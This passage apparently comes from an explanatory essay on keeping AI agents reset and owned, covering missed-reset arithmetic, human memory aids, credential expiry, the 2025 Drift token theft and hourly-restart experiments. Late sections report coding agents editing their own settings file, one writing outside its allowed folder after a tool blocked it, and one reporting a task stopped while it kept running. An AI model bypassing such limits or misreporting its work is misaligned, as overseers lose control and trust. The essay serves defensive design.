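*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) borrows a method from medicine and follows agents over a series of tasks. It found that agents checked their own work in 83% of their first ten tasks and 68% of later ones. Agents that had checked more often were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next task. The agents did this checking themselves, so no person had to remember to do it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a scheduler that reboots an agent's session if it has been silent for too long. The reboot makes up for starts missed by a program rather than resets missed by a person.

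Following agents over time would suit the missing study well. Researchers would need a list of a company's agents, the person responsible for each, the dates resets were due and a log of when they happened. They would also have to ask the person responsible about each missed reset soon afterwards, because only that person can say whether they forgot, postponed it or didn't know it was their job. Researchers would have to search separately for agents missing from the company's list.

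### Two hundred agents and a weekly reset

Without such a study, simple arithmetic can at least show how much each kind of omission would matter. Suppose the software company grows until it has 200 agents, that each needs a reset every week, and that people miss any given reset with a probability of 5%. The company should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 missed resets a week,

or about 520 a year. If the omissions are independent, the chance of a week with none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. A 95% success rate would be respectable for one person with one agent, but at this scale it means that some agents are always overdue.

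Most agents that miss a reset are not overdue for long, because they will probably get the next one. The expected number that have missed at least their last two resets is 200 × 0.05², or 0.5.

A more useful measure is the average time since an agent's last reset. Let *T* be the interval between scheduled resets and *p* the probability that people miss each one, independently of the others. At a random moment, the latest scheduled reset was due *T*/2 ago on average. If people missed it, the previous one was due *T* earlier, and so on back to a reset that took place.

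Let *m* be the average number of missed resets in this search. With probability *p* the latest reset was missed, which adds one, and from there the search starts again with the same average. So

*m* = *p*(1 + *m*), which gives *m* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Each missed reset adds *T* to the time, so the average time since the last reset is

*T*/2 + *Tp* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *T*(1 + *p*) ÷ (2(1 − *p*)).

The table gives the results for a weekly reset.

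| Probability of missing a reset | Average time since last reset | Agents out of 200 that missed at least their last two |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3.5 days | 0 |
| **0.05** | 3.9 days | 0.5 |
| **0.3** | 6.5 days | 18 |
| **0.9** | 66.5 days | 162 |
| **1** | Grows without limit | 200 |

Occasional lapses add little to the time since an agent's last reset. Even when people miss 30% of resets, about the rate at which interrupted participants forgot to clean the doughnut machine, the average agent has gone less than a week without one. The time rises steeply only when people miss nearly every reset. For an agent without an owner, *p* is 1, so the formula no longer gives a finite answer and the time since the last reset keeps growing.

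The calculation assumes that a missed reset stays undone until the next one is due. An engineer who notices on Tuesday that Monday's reset was missed, and does it then, would do better than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that missing one week's reset doesn't affect the chance of missing the next, which is less realistic. If the engineer responsible takes a three-week holiday and nobody covers for them, the resets are missed in a row and the average time is longer than the formula gives.

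### Ten lapses or ten agents without an owner

The same number of missed resets can have very different consequences. Two companies with 200 agents each could both miss 10 resets a week. At one, every agent has an owner who forgets 5% of the time. At the other, 190 agents have owners who never forget, and 10 have no owner.

At the company with forgetful owners, the average time since the last reset stays at 3.9 days. At the other company, once the 10 agents have gone a year without a reset, it is

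(190 × 3.5 + 10 × 365) ÷ 200 ≈ 21.6 days,

and it is still rising. A weekly report that says "10 resets missed" would look the same at both companies. The list of names would reveal the difference, because at one company it changes from week to week and at the other it never does.

Assigning owners to agents that have none also offers more to gain than making existing owners less forgetful. If the company with forgetful owners halved its rate of lapses to 2.5%, its average would fall only from 3.9 to 3.7 days. If it then found one more agent that nobody had reset for a year and gave it an owner, that agent's figure would fall from 365 days to less than four.

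How much this matters depends on whether the harm grows with time. For an unneeded payment key it probably does, because every week gives a thief another chance to find and use it. But if drift makes an agent's behaviour worse during the first few days and then levels off, an agent that is a year overdue may be no worse than one that is a week overdue. The two companies would then be about equally badly off, since each has 10 overdue agents at any time. A company with many forgetful owners and only one or two unowned agents might even do better to focus on the owners' lapses.

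A company also has to keep finding new owners for its agents as people change jobs. If one owner in ten changes jobs each year and nobody takes over their agents, a company that starts January with an owner for each of its 200 agents will have about 20 without one by the end of December. The obvious time to reassign an owner's agents is when the owner leaves, since the company already has to collect their laptop and close their accounts. For agents that are still left without an owner, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a time limit that shuts them down automatically.

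## Reminders, checklists and routines

Even when an agent has an owner, the owner can forget to reset it. The remedies people usually try first still rely on the owner to do the reset. The owner might plan the exact moment in advance, set an alarm, follow a checklist, ask a colleague to check, or attach the reset to something they already do. These aids help at different stages of remembering, so one that prevents one kind of lapse may not prevent another. Dismukes, in *Remembrance of Things Future*, recommends most of them but warns that the advice is mainly extrapolated from laboratory research and that few studies have tested how well it works in practice.

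### Plans that name the moment

An implementation intention is an if-then plan, such as "When Monday's handover meeting ends, I will restart the agent before I open a ticket." It helps at the first stage of remembering by giving the engineer a definite cue.

The measured benefit of if-then plans depends on how researchers assess it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, who found that these plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. It also cites an analysis of health behaviour that found effects of 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. The lower range is probably the better guide for a company, because it needs engineers to restart the agent, not just believe they have.

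Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023) note in *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* that the link these plans create between the cue and the action tends to break down under a heavy mental load, which is when a busy engineer most needs it. The link can also outlast the task, so people respond to the cue when they no longer should. An engineer who has handed the agent over to a colleague might still restart it after the meeting and interrupt a refund.

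People may also never see the cue they planned. A friend of Dismukes put a bag of books against the door to remember to take it to work, then left the house by another door. Dismukes suggests picking several cues in case plans change.

### Reminders that arrive at the right moment

An alarm helps people notice that a restart is due, and its timing seems to matter more than whether they can see it. In the air traffic control simulation in *Designing memory aids to facilitate intentions to deviate from routine* (2009), participants normally pressed one key to accept an aircraft into their sector but had to press a different key for certain aircraft. They forgot this instruction as often as people with no aid when the display showed it all the time, but did better when it flashed just as they needed it.

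*Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation* (Loft, Smith and Bhaskara, 2011) also found that only aids that signalled the right moment reduced errors. The two papers are too similar to count as independent evidence, but the result fits the tracker game, where only a cue just before the last step prevented the error.

Dismukes had a similar experience at work. The support staff asked everyone to leave their computers running every Tuesday for a backup, so Dismukes stuck a note to the edge of the screen. By Tuesday, the note had become so familiar that Dismukes switched the computer off as usual.

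A red mark that stays on the company's dashboard until someone restarts the agent could go unnoticed in the same way, even by an engineer who opens the dashboard every day. A message that arrives when the restart is due is more likely to get attention, but the engineer can dismiss it and carry on with a ticket. Dismukes describes an experiment in which people remembered an intention but had to wait before acting on it. A five-second delay made them slightly more likely to forget, and longer delays of up to 40 seconds did not increase forgetting further. The message should therefore arrive when the engineer is free to act, or repeat until the server logs a restart.

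The alarm should stop repeating once the engineer has shut down and reset the agent. In another study Dismukes describes, older patients had to press a key once during each block of a task. A sound made them much less likely to forget but no less likely to press the key twice. An engineer who hears the alarm again might likewise restart the agent a second time.

### How people decide to set a reminder

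People decide whether to set a reminder partly by guessing how likely they are to forget. Tsai and Gilbert (2025), in *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, asked people to press the space bar 10, 20 or 30 seconds after an instruction while they compared letters on a screen. In half the blocks, participants could click a button that would make the clock flash at the right time. In the first experiment, the 52 participants set reminders for 40% of the 10-second delays and 58% of the 30-second delays.

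In the second experiment, half of the 96 participants could see the clock only by pressing a key. Excluding people who never set a reminder, this group set reminders for 89% of the 30-second delays, compared with 64% for those who could always see the clock. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* similarly found that people set more reminders when they had more to remember and when they faced interruptions.

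So people ask for help when a task gets harder, but they don't judge the difficulty very well. In Tsai and Gilbert's first experiment, the participants whose confidence fell most as the delays got longer also increased their reminder use most, but their accuracy didn't fall any more than other people's. In the second experiment, this pattern was clear only in the group with the hidden clock.

Feedback on their memory may help people decide when to use reminders. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people completed five practice trials in which they predicted how much they would remember and then learned how well they had done. Afterwards they chose more sensibly between relying on memory and using reminders, which earned them fewer points. Making predictions without feedback did not help.

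An engineer would need five months to get as much feedback on a monthly restart, and only if someone pointed out the restarts they had missed. Participants in these experiments also had a reminder button in front of them, and tended to use reminders too much in tasks like Ngai and Gilbert's. The engineer has to think of setting an alarm, and may consider a monthly restart too simple to need one. The company can avoid relying on the engineer's judgement by setting the alarm when it assigns the task.

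### What happens when a trusted reminder fails

People who rely on an alarm may try less hard to remember the task themselves. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) tested this with 320 students, who learned pairs of words such as DUNE and MANOR. Later, while sorting real words from made-up ones, they had to press the space bar when they saw DUNE and then type MANOR.

One group never got reminders. The others did the task once with the word pairs displayed at the top of the screen, so they learned that these reminders worked. Before a second session with new pairs, the researchers told some of them that the reminders would certainly appear again, and others that there was a 50% chance. The reminders actually appeared for about half of the participants in each of these groups.

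| What participants expected | Accuracy when reminders appeared | Accuracy when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain reminders** | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| **A 50% chance of reminders** | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| **No reminders** | – | 0.24 and 0.29 (two groups) |

Students who trusted the reminders completely did worse without them than students who had never had any. Dupre and Ball call this drop suggestive because the statistical evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.78, where values below 3 count as inconclusive). They had much stronger evidence that expecting reminders changed what students thought about during the wait. When asked during the wait, students who were sure they would get reminders were thinking about the word pairs 13–16% of the time, compared with 36–45% for those who expected none.

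The figures also show how often a trusted reminder has to appear to be better than none. If it appears with probability *r*, average accuracy is

0.76*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*) = 0.15 + 0.61*r*.

This exceeds the accuracy *b* of people who never get reminders when

*r* > (*b* − 0.15) ÷ 0.61.

The threshold is about 15% with *b* = 0.24 and about 23% with *b* = 0.29. By this measure, a reminder that fails three times out of four is still at least about as good as no reminder, so the risk of overreliance is a weak reason not to set an alarm.

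But the threshold may be quite different for a monthly restart, because the students waited only minutes, whereas an engineer has to remember for weeks. An engineer without an alarm might forget nearly every time, so relying on one could hardly make things worse. Or the engineer might have another reminder, such as a note in a diary. If the other reminder led to a restart 60% of the time, and an engineer who trusted the alarm stopped using it and restarted the agent only 15% of the time when the alarm failed, the alarm would have to work about 74% of the time to be worthwhile. Also, the students' reminders stayed on the screen and included the answer, while an alarm goes off once and can easily come at a bad moment.

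The calculation also assumes that each failure is independent of the others. Suppose the alarm is an entry in one engineer's calendar. It works every month for two years, until the engineer leaves and the company closes the account, and then it never goes off again. This is a silent failure, because there is no sign that the alarm has stopped. An alarm that goes to the whole support team would at least keep working after one person left.

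Airline pilots seem to rely on alarms in a similar way. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights and recorded every departure from procedure, however small. One pilot should call out "1,000 feet to go" shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, and a chime sounds at about the same point. Pilots left out this call, or made it only after the chime, about 140 times, which the researchers estimate was a third of the times it was required. Pilots have only a few seconds to make the call, so inattention isn't the only explanation. But a pilot who waits for the chime provides no protection if someone has set the wrong altitude and the chime doesn't sound.

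### How checklists go wrong

A checklist helps people remember and complete every step, but it doesn't prompt them to start, so the engineer needs another cue to open it. The best results come from medicine. Dismukes cites a study in which surgical checklists cut complications from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, though the study didn't report which errors became less common.

Berman's observations show in more detail how skilled people misuse checklists. In the cockpit, one pilot normally reads out each item, and the other checks it and gives a set answer. Berman recorded 194 deviations from checklist procedure, about three per flight.

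| What the pilots did | Times |
|---|---|
| **Used the checklist to set the controls, instead of setting them first and then checking** | 48 |
| **Answered without looking first, or gave a wrong answer** | 43 |
| **Left out an item or answered it incompletely** | 42 |
| **Started the checklist at a bad time** | 31 |
| **Ran the checklist from memory** | 17 |
| **Did not call for the checklist** | 13 |

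These numbers are small compared with the opportunities for error. One airline's ten checklists had 197 items in total, counting questions and answers separately, and Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% per opportunity. Berman was also the only observer and had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads.

Pilots had put off some of the missing items and then forgotten them. Other omissions followed an interruption, but in many cases nothing had visibly disturbed the crew. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots who answered without looking may have relied on their memory of setting the control a moment earlier, which they can confuse with a memory from a previous flight. Others may have looked but seen what they expected, because the item had been correct on almost every previous flight.

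Such errors are occasionally fatal. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressure control on manual, apparently because maintenance workers had left it that way. The crew missed the setting while preparing the aircraft and again during two checklists. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and failed to catch the mistake with the checklist.

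An engineer restarting the support agent should probably read each step and then do it. This was the most common fault in the cockpit, because pilots are supposed to set the controls from memory first and then use the checklist to check them. But an engineer who restarts the agent once a month won't know the steps well enough to do that. Airlines mostly use read-and-do checklists for emergencies, which crews also rarely practise.

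The wording of checklist items also matters. Someone can easily answer yes to "Background scripts checked?" without looking, which is harder to do with "How many background scripts are running?" Dismukes and Berman similarly advise airlines to split up items that cover several components and to specify an answer for each.

According to Dismukes, some pilots who are interrupted during a checklist put it between the throttle levers, so they can't advance the throttles for take-off without seeing it. The engineer can get the same effect by leaving the agent stopped until the list is complete. If a phone call interrupts the work, the engineer will notice the growing queue of tickets and return to the checklist.

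### Checks by a second person

A second person can't stop the engineer from forgetting, but may notice the omission in time to fix it. Airlines rely heavily on such checks, with each pilot monitoring the other. Even so, the crews Berman observed corrected only 18% of the departures from procedure he recorded.

That figure partly reflects how many trivial departures he wrote down. Dismukes and Berman cite another study of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they dealt with 63%. The differences between kinds of mistake are more informative. Crews corrected 32 of 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems but only one of 113 omitted verifications. An omitted verification is harder to notice than a wrongly set switch because it leaves nothing to see. A missed restart is more like an omitted verification, because the agent keeps answering tickets.

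When captains were monitoring, they corrected 27.9% of the first officer's departures from procedure, while first officers corrected only 12.1% of the captain's. First officers may have noticed fewer of them, or noticed as many and kept quiet. If the company asks a junior colleague to check on a senior engineer, it should make clear that pointing out a missed restart is part of the job.

The colleague also needs to look at the agent, for example by reading its start time from the server, so that the check doesn't depend on the engineer's memory. If they just ask "Did you restart it?", the engineer may be remembering last month's restart, and the check will add almost nothing. The colleague can also forget to do this, so the check needs its own cue.

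### Attaching the reset to an existing habit

Dismukes recommends linking a repeated task to an established habit, such as taking medicine when brushing one's teeth. The habit becomes the cue, which turns a time-based intention into an event-based one. This mainly helps people notice when the task is due.

Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they receive clearance to land, so that they can later look at the switch to see whether they have it. But this fails if nobody looks at the switch before touchdown. Berman saw one pilot who had formed a habit of checking it at 500 feet on every approach. Dismukes and Berman believe that this habit makes the technique much more effective, but they give no figures to support it.

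The habit has to recur about as often as the task. The support staff's handover meeting is weekly and the restart is less frequent, so an engineer who plans to "restart the agent at the handover" still has to remember which meeting. A small action at every meeting, such as reading out the date of the last restart, works better because the staff repeat it every week and can tell from the date whether a restart is due.

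### A reset routine for the support agent

A reset routine can combine several of these aids. Suppose the company requires a reset at least every 30 days, and the support staff hold their handover meeting every Monday at 9:00. The chair reads out the number of days since the last reset. If it is 24 or more, the agent would pass the 30-day limit before the next meeting, so a named engineer resets it that morning. A named deputy takes over when the engineer is away.

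This normally produces a reset every 28 days and avoids the 35-day gaps that come from resetting on the first Monday of the month. If the engineer forgets, the chair will read out "35 days" the following week.

| Step | What happens | Why it happens at this point |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The chair reads the last reset date from the record and compares it with the start time on the server | Everyone is present, and a false or missing entry shows up |
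| **2** | The engineer pauses new tickets, lets any open refund finish and stops the agent | A restart in the middle of a refund could cause a second payment |
| **3** | The engineer counts the background scripts, scheduled jobs and active keys, and skims the memory files | The agent can't change anything during the count |
| **4** | The engineer removes whatever has no current purpose and tests that each revoked key no longer works | The counts show how much there is to review |
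| **5** | The engineer completes the record | After the restart, the job would feel finished |
| **6** | The engineer starts the agent in a new session with an empty context | The waiting tickets make this step hard to forget |

Step 1 includes the comparison because a crash can restart the agent without anyone clearing up after it. The server would then show a recent start time even though the last full reset was weeks ago. An engineer might also fill in the record and then be called away before restarting the agent.

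The record should include the date, the engineer's name, the three counts, what the engineer removed, and a reason for anything left running. The following month's engineer can then see whether an extra script has appeared. The record also has to be somewhere people will look. Dismukes makes this point about pill organisers, which show whether someone has taken today's dose but help only if the person sees them at the right time. In one study of arthritis patients, only one in three types of organiser on sale seemed to improve how reliably people took their medicine. For the support agent, the obvious place is the page the chair already reads from at the handover.

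Nobody has tested this routine, and it has obvious weak points. The staff may cancel the meeting, or the chair may skip the item when there is a lot to discuss. An engineer in a hurry could copy last month's counts. The agent is also unavailable while the engineer works through the steps, so people will be tempted to shorten the routine on busy Mondays.

### What a routine may add beyond the reset

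People may value a manual reset routine for more than the reset itself, because it makes someone look at the agent regularly and practise stopping it. With an automatic overnight restart, no one would have to do either.

There is some indirect evidence that regular checks are useful. Berman saw pilots catch problems that no procedure required them to look for, such as a first officer who noticed during the take-off roll that the captain hadn't engaged the automatic throttle. An engineer who skims the support agent's memory files might similarly find a note about a refund policy the company has since withdrawn. But Berman's observations are individual examples with no comparison group, and pilots on the same flights also answered checklist items without looking. An engineer who finds nothing wrong for eleven months may also check less carefully in the twelfth.

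Regular inspection might also teach the engineer what normal behaviour looks like. The owner who shut down Flux in a panic might have left it running if they had been more familiar with the agents' logs, though this is speculation.

The case for practising the stop is stronger, because every reset tests whether stopping the agent still works, even if the engineer gets no better at doing it. A routine reset can reveal that the engineer's login has expired or that a script keeps running after the agent stops, and it is much better to find that out then than in an emergency.

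There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the practice also prepares engineers for a real emergency. The routine teaches them to let an open refund finish before they stop the agent. If the agent starts paying refunds to the wrong customers, they need to stop it immediately, and the habit of waiting could delay them. The company could reduce this risk by having engineers occasionally practise an abrupt stop on a test copy of the agent that has no access to real payments.

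## Automatic expiry, time limits and session resets

Somebody has to start a reset routine, so an agent that everyone forgets keeps running. With an interlock, a forgotten agent automatically loses its access, context or permission to run. Suppose the support agent's payment key stops working every Friday at 17:00 unless a manager renews it. A manager who forgets will hear on Monday from customers waiting for refunds. An agent without an owner also loses its key, because nobody renews it.

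### What starts the clock and what happens at zero

| Mechanism | What starts the clock | What renews it | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-lived credential** | A service issues the credential with an end time | The agent's software requests a new one | Other systems reject it |
| **Lease** | Someone grants a permission for a set time | A person or program extends it before it ends | The permission ends |
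| **Watchdog timer** | The agent starts | Each expected signal | The timer restarts the agent, stops it or raises an alarm |
| **Limit on time, turns or spending** | A task or accounting period begins | Usually nothing until the next task or period | The work pauses or ends |
| **Scheduled session restart** | A session begins, or the last activity ends | Nothing, or new activity | The agent gets a new session with an empty context |

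A short-lived credential is a lease that the receiving system enforces. A payment system, for example, compares a key's end time with its own clock and refuses the key once that time has passed, so no other program has to run when the key expires.

A watchdog timer counts down and restarts whenever it receives the expected signal. If the support agent should report every 5 minutes and the timer runs for 15, the agent can miss two reports in a row, but a third missed report triggers the timer. However, a background script can keep sending reports every 5 minutes while the agent repeats the same failed lookup all night. A signal sent after each completed ticket is better evidence of useful work, but it also stops when there are no tickets.

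Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the agents have no counterpart to an operating system's watchdog, so a hung agent can go unnoticed. *Springdrift* restarts processes that crash. During its 23-day deployment, it handled 714 timed-out calls to language models and several crashes without help from the operator. This kind of supervision keeps an agent running but does not end a job that nobody needs.

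*Springdrift* also limits its specialist sub-agents to between 5 and 10 turns by default. Spending limits are less common inside agents. Li, Huang and colleagues found no token budget, but an organisation can impose a spending limit from outside. Anthropic (2026) documents a gateway with spending limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, which shows users when their limit will reset. If work resumes after the reset, the limit has paused the work without ending it.

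OpenClaw can restart a session on a daily clock, an idle clock or both. If both are set, the session restarts when the first one runs out. The daily clock depends on when the session began, so activity can't extend it. The idle clock starts again only when a person or an outside channel interacts with the agent. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs don't count. If they did, a background check every 30 minutes would keep a session from ever being idle for an hour.

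OpenClaw's two reset timers are now optional. In July 2026, it still reset sessions daily at 4:00 by default, but by November it had no automatic reset by default and used compaction to manage the context as it grew.

### The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025

In August 2025, thieves used tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Drift reached those accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without the user's password. Google's security researchers reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thefts ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations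 that might have been affected.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that someone had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, points out that many of the tokens were months old and argues that credentials should be short-lived and renewed only while needed. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. The case also doesn't fully fit the argument, because companies that were still using Drift needed the connection. A rule that revokes access at the end of a task would have left their tokens active.

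A shorter lifetime would have helped less than it seems, because the thieves took both access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token opens the customer's account and may last only an hour, but a refresh token lets its holder get a new one when it expires. Someone with both can keep renewing access just as Drift did.

The customer's system can limit the use of a stolen refresh token. It can give the token a final expiry date that renewal doesn't extend, or accept it only with a secret that the agent's provider stores elsewhere. It can also replace the token at every use, so that a second attempt to use the old one reveals that somebody has a copy. None of these measures would reliably shut out a thief who is still inside the provider's systems and can copy each new token. But a final expiry date limits the damage from a single theft, and Larsen and colleagues similarly advise Salesforce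 customers to set session timeouts.

### An agent that restarts every hour

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, restarted AI agents every hour for 30 hours. To see what an agent does without a task, they gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. In the main experiment, 13 agents ran separately on Claude Opus 4.7.

Cloos and colleagues found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though the coding assistant already used compaction to summarise long conversations. The researchers don't explain why, but an agent that reads a summary of an idle stretch may still conclude that it has nothing left to do. A separate program restarted the agents every hour, which helped.

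| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| **0** | The program starts a session with the word "Begin" and gives the agent its notes |
| **0 to 55** | The agent does what it likes, and an automatic message asks it to continue whenever it stops |
| **55** | A message warns the agent of the reset and asks it to update its memory files |
| **60** | The session ends and the island returns to its starting state, but the agent's files remain |

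The agent has two main memory files. One holds knowledge and techniques, and the next session receives it in full. The other is a log of events, and the next session receives a one-line summary of each entry. The agent can open the files for more detail.

With this arrangement, the agents stayed busy for most of the 30 hours. They built towers, bowled with the rock and drew constellations with the cubes. Some still took long rests, and one replied with only a full stop to several requests to continue.

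Cloos and colleagues describe the benefit of restarting as a practical finding and report no measurements comparing agents with and without hourly restarts. The island also returned to its starting state each hour, so fresh surroundings may have contributed to the renewed activity. Cloos and colleagues expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks.

The support agent would need a different kind of warning. The island agents only had to save their notes, because the restart also undid whatever they had built or broken. A company can't roll its customers' accounts back an hour, so the support agent would also have to finish or cancel any refund in progress.

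### Errors that pass from one session to the next

The memory files were useful overall. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the experienced agents one hour to place as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, and compared them with agents whose files were blank. The experienced agents placed 10.3 objects on average, and the agents with blank files placed 3.5.

In a tower-building test, however, two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. Another weak builder had wrongly recorded that the command for placing a block was unreliable for stacking and that throwing was better. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief from that agent's files, its towers became significantly taller.

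The agents had instructions to separate verified facts from guesses and to rewrite any belief that proved wrong. These instructions helped only if an agent tested the belief again. One agent had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried at a greater height and succeeded. But an agent that believes placing blocks doesn't work has less reason to try. Similarly, a support agent that has wrongly recorded that the refund tool is broken might avoid it in every session and never discover the mistake.

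An agent's files can also carry a habit from one session to the next. One island agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that was missing. Restarting the agent gave it a new context but did not end the habit. Agents also rarely deleted anything from their files, so each session began with more old text than the one before.

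*Springdrift* applies a gradual form of expiry to stored facts. Its confidence in a fact after *t* days is

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/30),

where *c*₀ is the initial confidence. The confidence therefore halves every 30 days. Suppose the support agent stored the manager's permission for 500-dollar refunds in March and the withdrawal of that permission 60 days later, with equal initial confidence. The old permission would then always have a quarter of the confidence of the withdrawal. But a true fact fades as fast as a false one, and a low score doesn't prevent the agent from acting on an old permission if the withdrawal never reached its memory.

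### Software rejuvenation and the choice of interval

Scheduled restarts are much older than AI agents. In 1995, Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories described the practice, which they called software rejuvenation. Long-running programs tend to accumulate faults, such as memory they never release. The researchers proposed stopping the program at a convenient time, cleaning up its internal state and starting it again.

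In one model of software failure, a program begins in a robust state and at some point enters a state in which it is likely to fail. A planned restart returns it to the robust state with less disruption than a failure would cause. This helps only if the risk of failure rises as the program runs. If the chance of failure in the next hour is always the same, a restart takes time without making the program less likely to fail.

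A simple calculation shows the trade-off between restarting too often and too late. Let each restart cost *c* minutes of work. Suppose that *t* hours after a restart, the agent is losing *a* × *t* minutes of useful work per hour. Over an interval of *T* hours, the gradual decline costs *aT*²/2 minutes, so the average loss per hour is

*c*/*T* + *aT*/2.

Frequent restarts increase the first term and late ones increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

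*T* = √(2*c*/*a*).

On the island, the warning gave agents five minutes to save their notes. If they used all five minutes, restarting every hour would be best when *a* = 10, which means that an agent loses 10 more minutes of each hour for every hour since its restart and is completely idle after six hours. This roughly matches the slowdown "after a few hours", but Cloos and colleagues don't present an hour as the best interval.

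The estimate doesn't have to be precise. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the average loss by only 25%. The formula doesn't apply when the harm comes all at once, as with the Boeing 787's generator counters, where the interval only has to be shorter than the time the counters take to reach their limit. It also can't set the lifetime of an unneeded payment key, which costs the company nothing until somebody misuses it.

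### Renewal by the agent itself

If the support agent's own software renews its payment key, each renewal shows only that the software is running, not that anyone still needs the agent. Ordinary login systems have a similar weakness. Auth0, a login service, counts silent authentication, a request that requires no login screen, as activity that keeps a session active. A program that regularly makes such requests could prevent the session from timing out for inactivity, so the session also needs a maximum lifetime that activity can't extend.

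An agent may also be able to change its own limit. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in isolated containers. With approval checks switched off, each could write to its own settings file. They didn't test whether the products then used the altered settings, but a company still shouldn't keep a session limit in a file that the agent can edit.

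Blocking one way to access the file may not be enough. In all five runs of another test, the model in Gemini CLI used the command line to write a file outside its permitted folder. In four of those runs, the file tool had already blocked the write.

The clock that agents rely on also needs protection. A false date in a note changed none of the agents' decisions in 30 runs, because they checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. An instruction such as "stop issuing refunds after 30 June" is therefore weaker than a key that the payment system will refuse from 1 July.

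### Processes and accounts outside the limit

Ending a session may leave its programs running. Li, Huang and colleagues asked each coding agent to stop a background task, then checked which processes were running in the container. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the task properly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Each product gave the same result in all five runs.

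These results apply to particular versions of products that may have changed since, but they are still a good reason to run the support agent in a container or virtual machine that shuts down when the session ends. The operating system can then stop every process inside, including those missing from the agent's list. Sub-agents need to be contained in the same way, since they had their parents' permission to write files in all 45 runs of a separate test.

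A restart can also resume work by design. After its gateway restarts, OpenClaw tells each agent that was working to check its files, processes and outside actions, then continue. It skips the session if the person responsible has since been removed or lost access. But an operator who restarts the gateway to end a runaway job may find the agent working again a minute later.

Resetting or deleting a local container does not revoke access to accounts in other systems. After the Drift theft, CPO Magazine reported that by 3 September Salesloft had replaced the keys it managed centrally, but customers who managed their own connections had to revoke their keys by hand. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious activity. An expiry date on Drift's access would have left those tokens valid. A support agent's ticket history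 can contain similar secrets.

### Restarts that silently stop happening

A scheduled restart won't happen if the scheduler fails, and the agent will look the same either way. If a nightly restart had been one of the buggy scheduled tasks in the study by Shapira and colleagues, it would often have failed too.

A software update can have the same effect. An operator who relied on OpenClaw's default 4:00 restart without writing it into the configuration could have lost it when the default changed. Nothing would go wrong the next morning, but the context would keep growing and compaction would keep summarising it.

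Time zones can cause a less noticeable mistake. The hour of the daily reset is in UTC in LibreFang, but in OpenClaw it is in the local time of the machine that runs it. If a company in Los Angeles entered 4 in both, OpenClaw's reset would happen at 4:00 and LibreFang's at 20:00 or 21:00, when customers may still be writing.

The company can guard against these failures by checking that the reset happened, as well as that it was scheduled. A separate program could check the current session's age every hour and raise an alarm if it exceeds 25 hours. That program can fail too, so it should send a message every day, even when there is no problem. Staff may overlook a missing message, but if the program only sent alarms, they couldn't tell from its silence whether it had failed.

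### Expiry in the middle of a task

Suppose the support agent sends a refund request at 16:59:58 and its key expires at 17:00. The payment system may have paid the refund, but the agent can't check with its old key. Repeating the request with a new key risks the same double payment as a careless restart. OpenClaw warns that a restart doesn't prove an outside action happened exactly once, so it tells agents to inspect uncertain results before repeating anything.

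Stopping new work before the deadline is better. If a refund never takes longer than two minutes, the company can block new refunds two minutes before the key expires and let the open ones finish. Each refund should also carry a fixed reference number so that the payment system can detect a repeated request.

This is harder for jobs of unpredictable length. OpenClaw's private "incognito" sessions expire 24 hours after they begin, which stops any active work and deletes the conversation. That suits a session meant to leave little behind, but not a two-day data migration, which might stop with half the records in each system.

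### Limits that people keep extending

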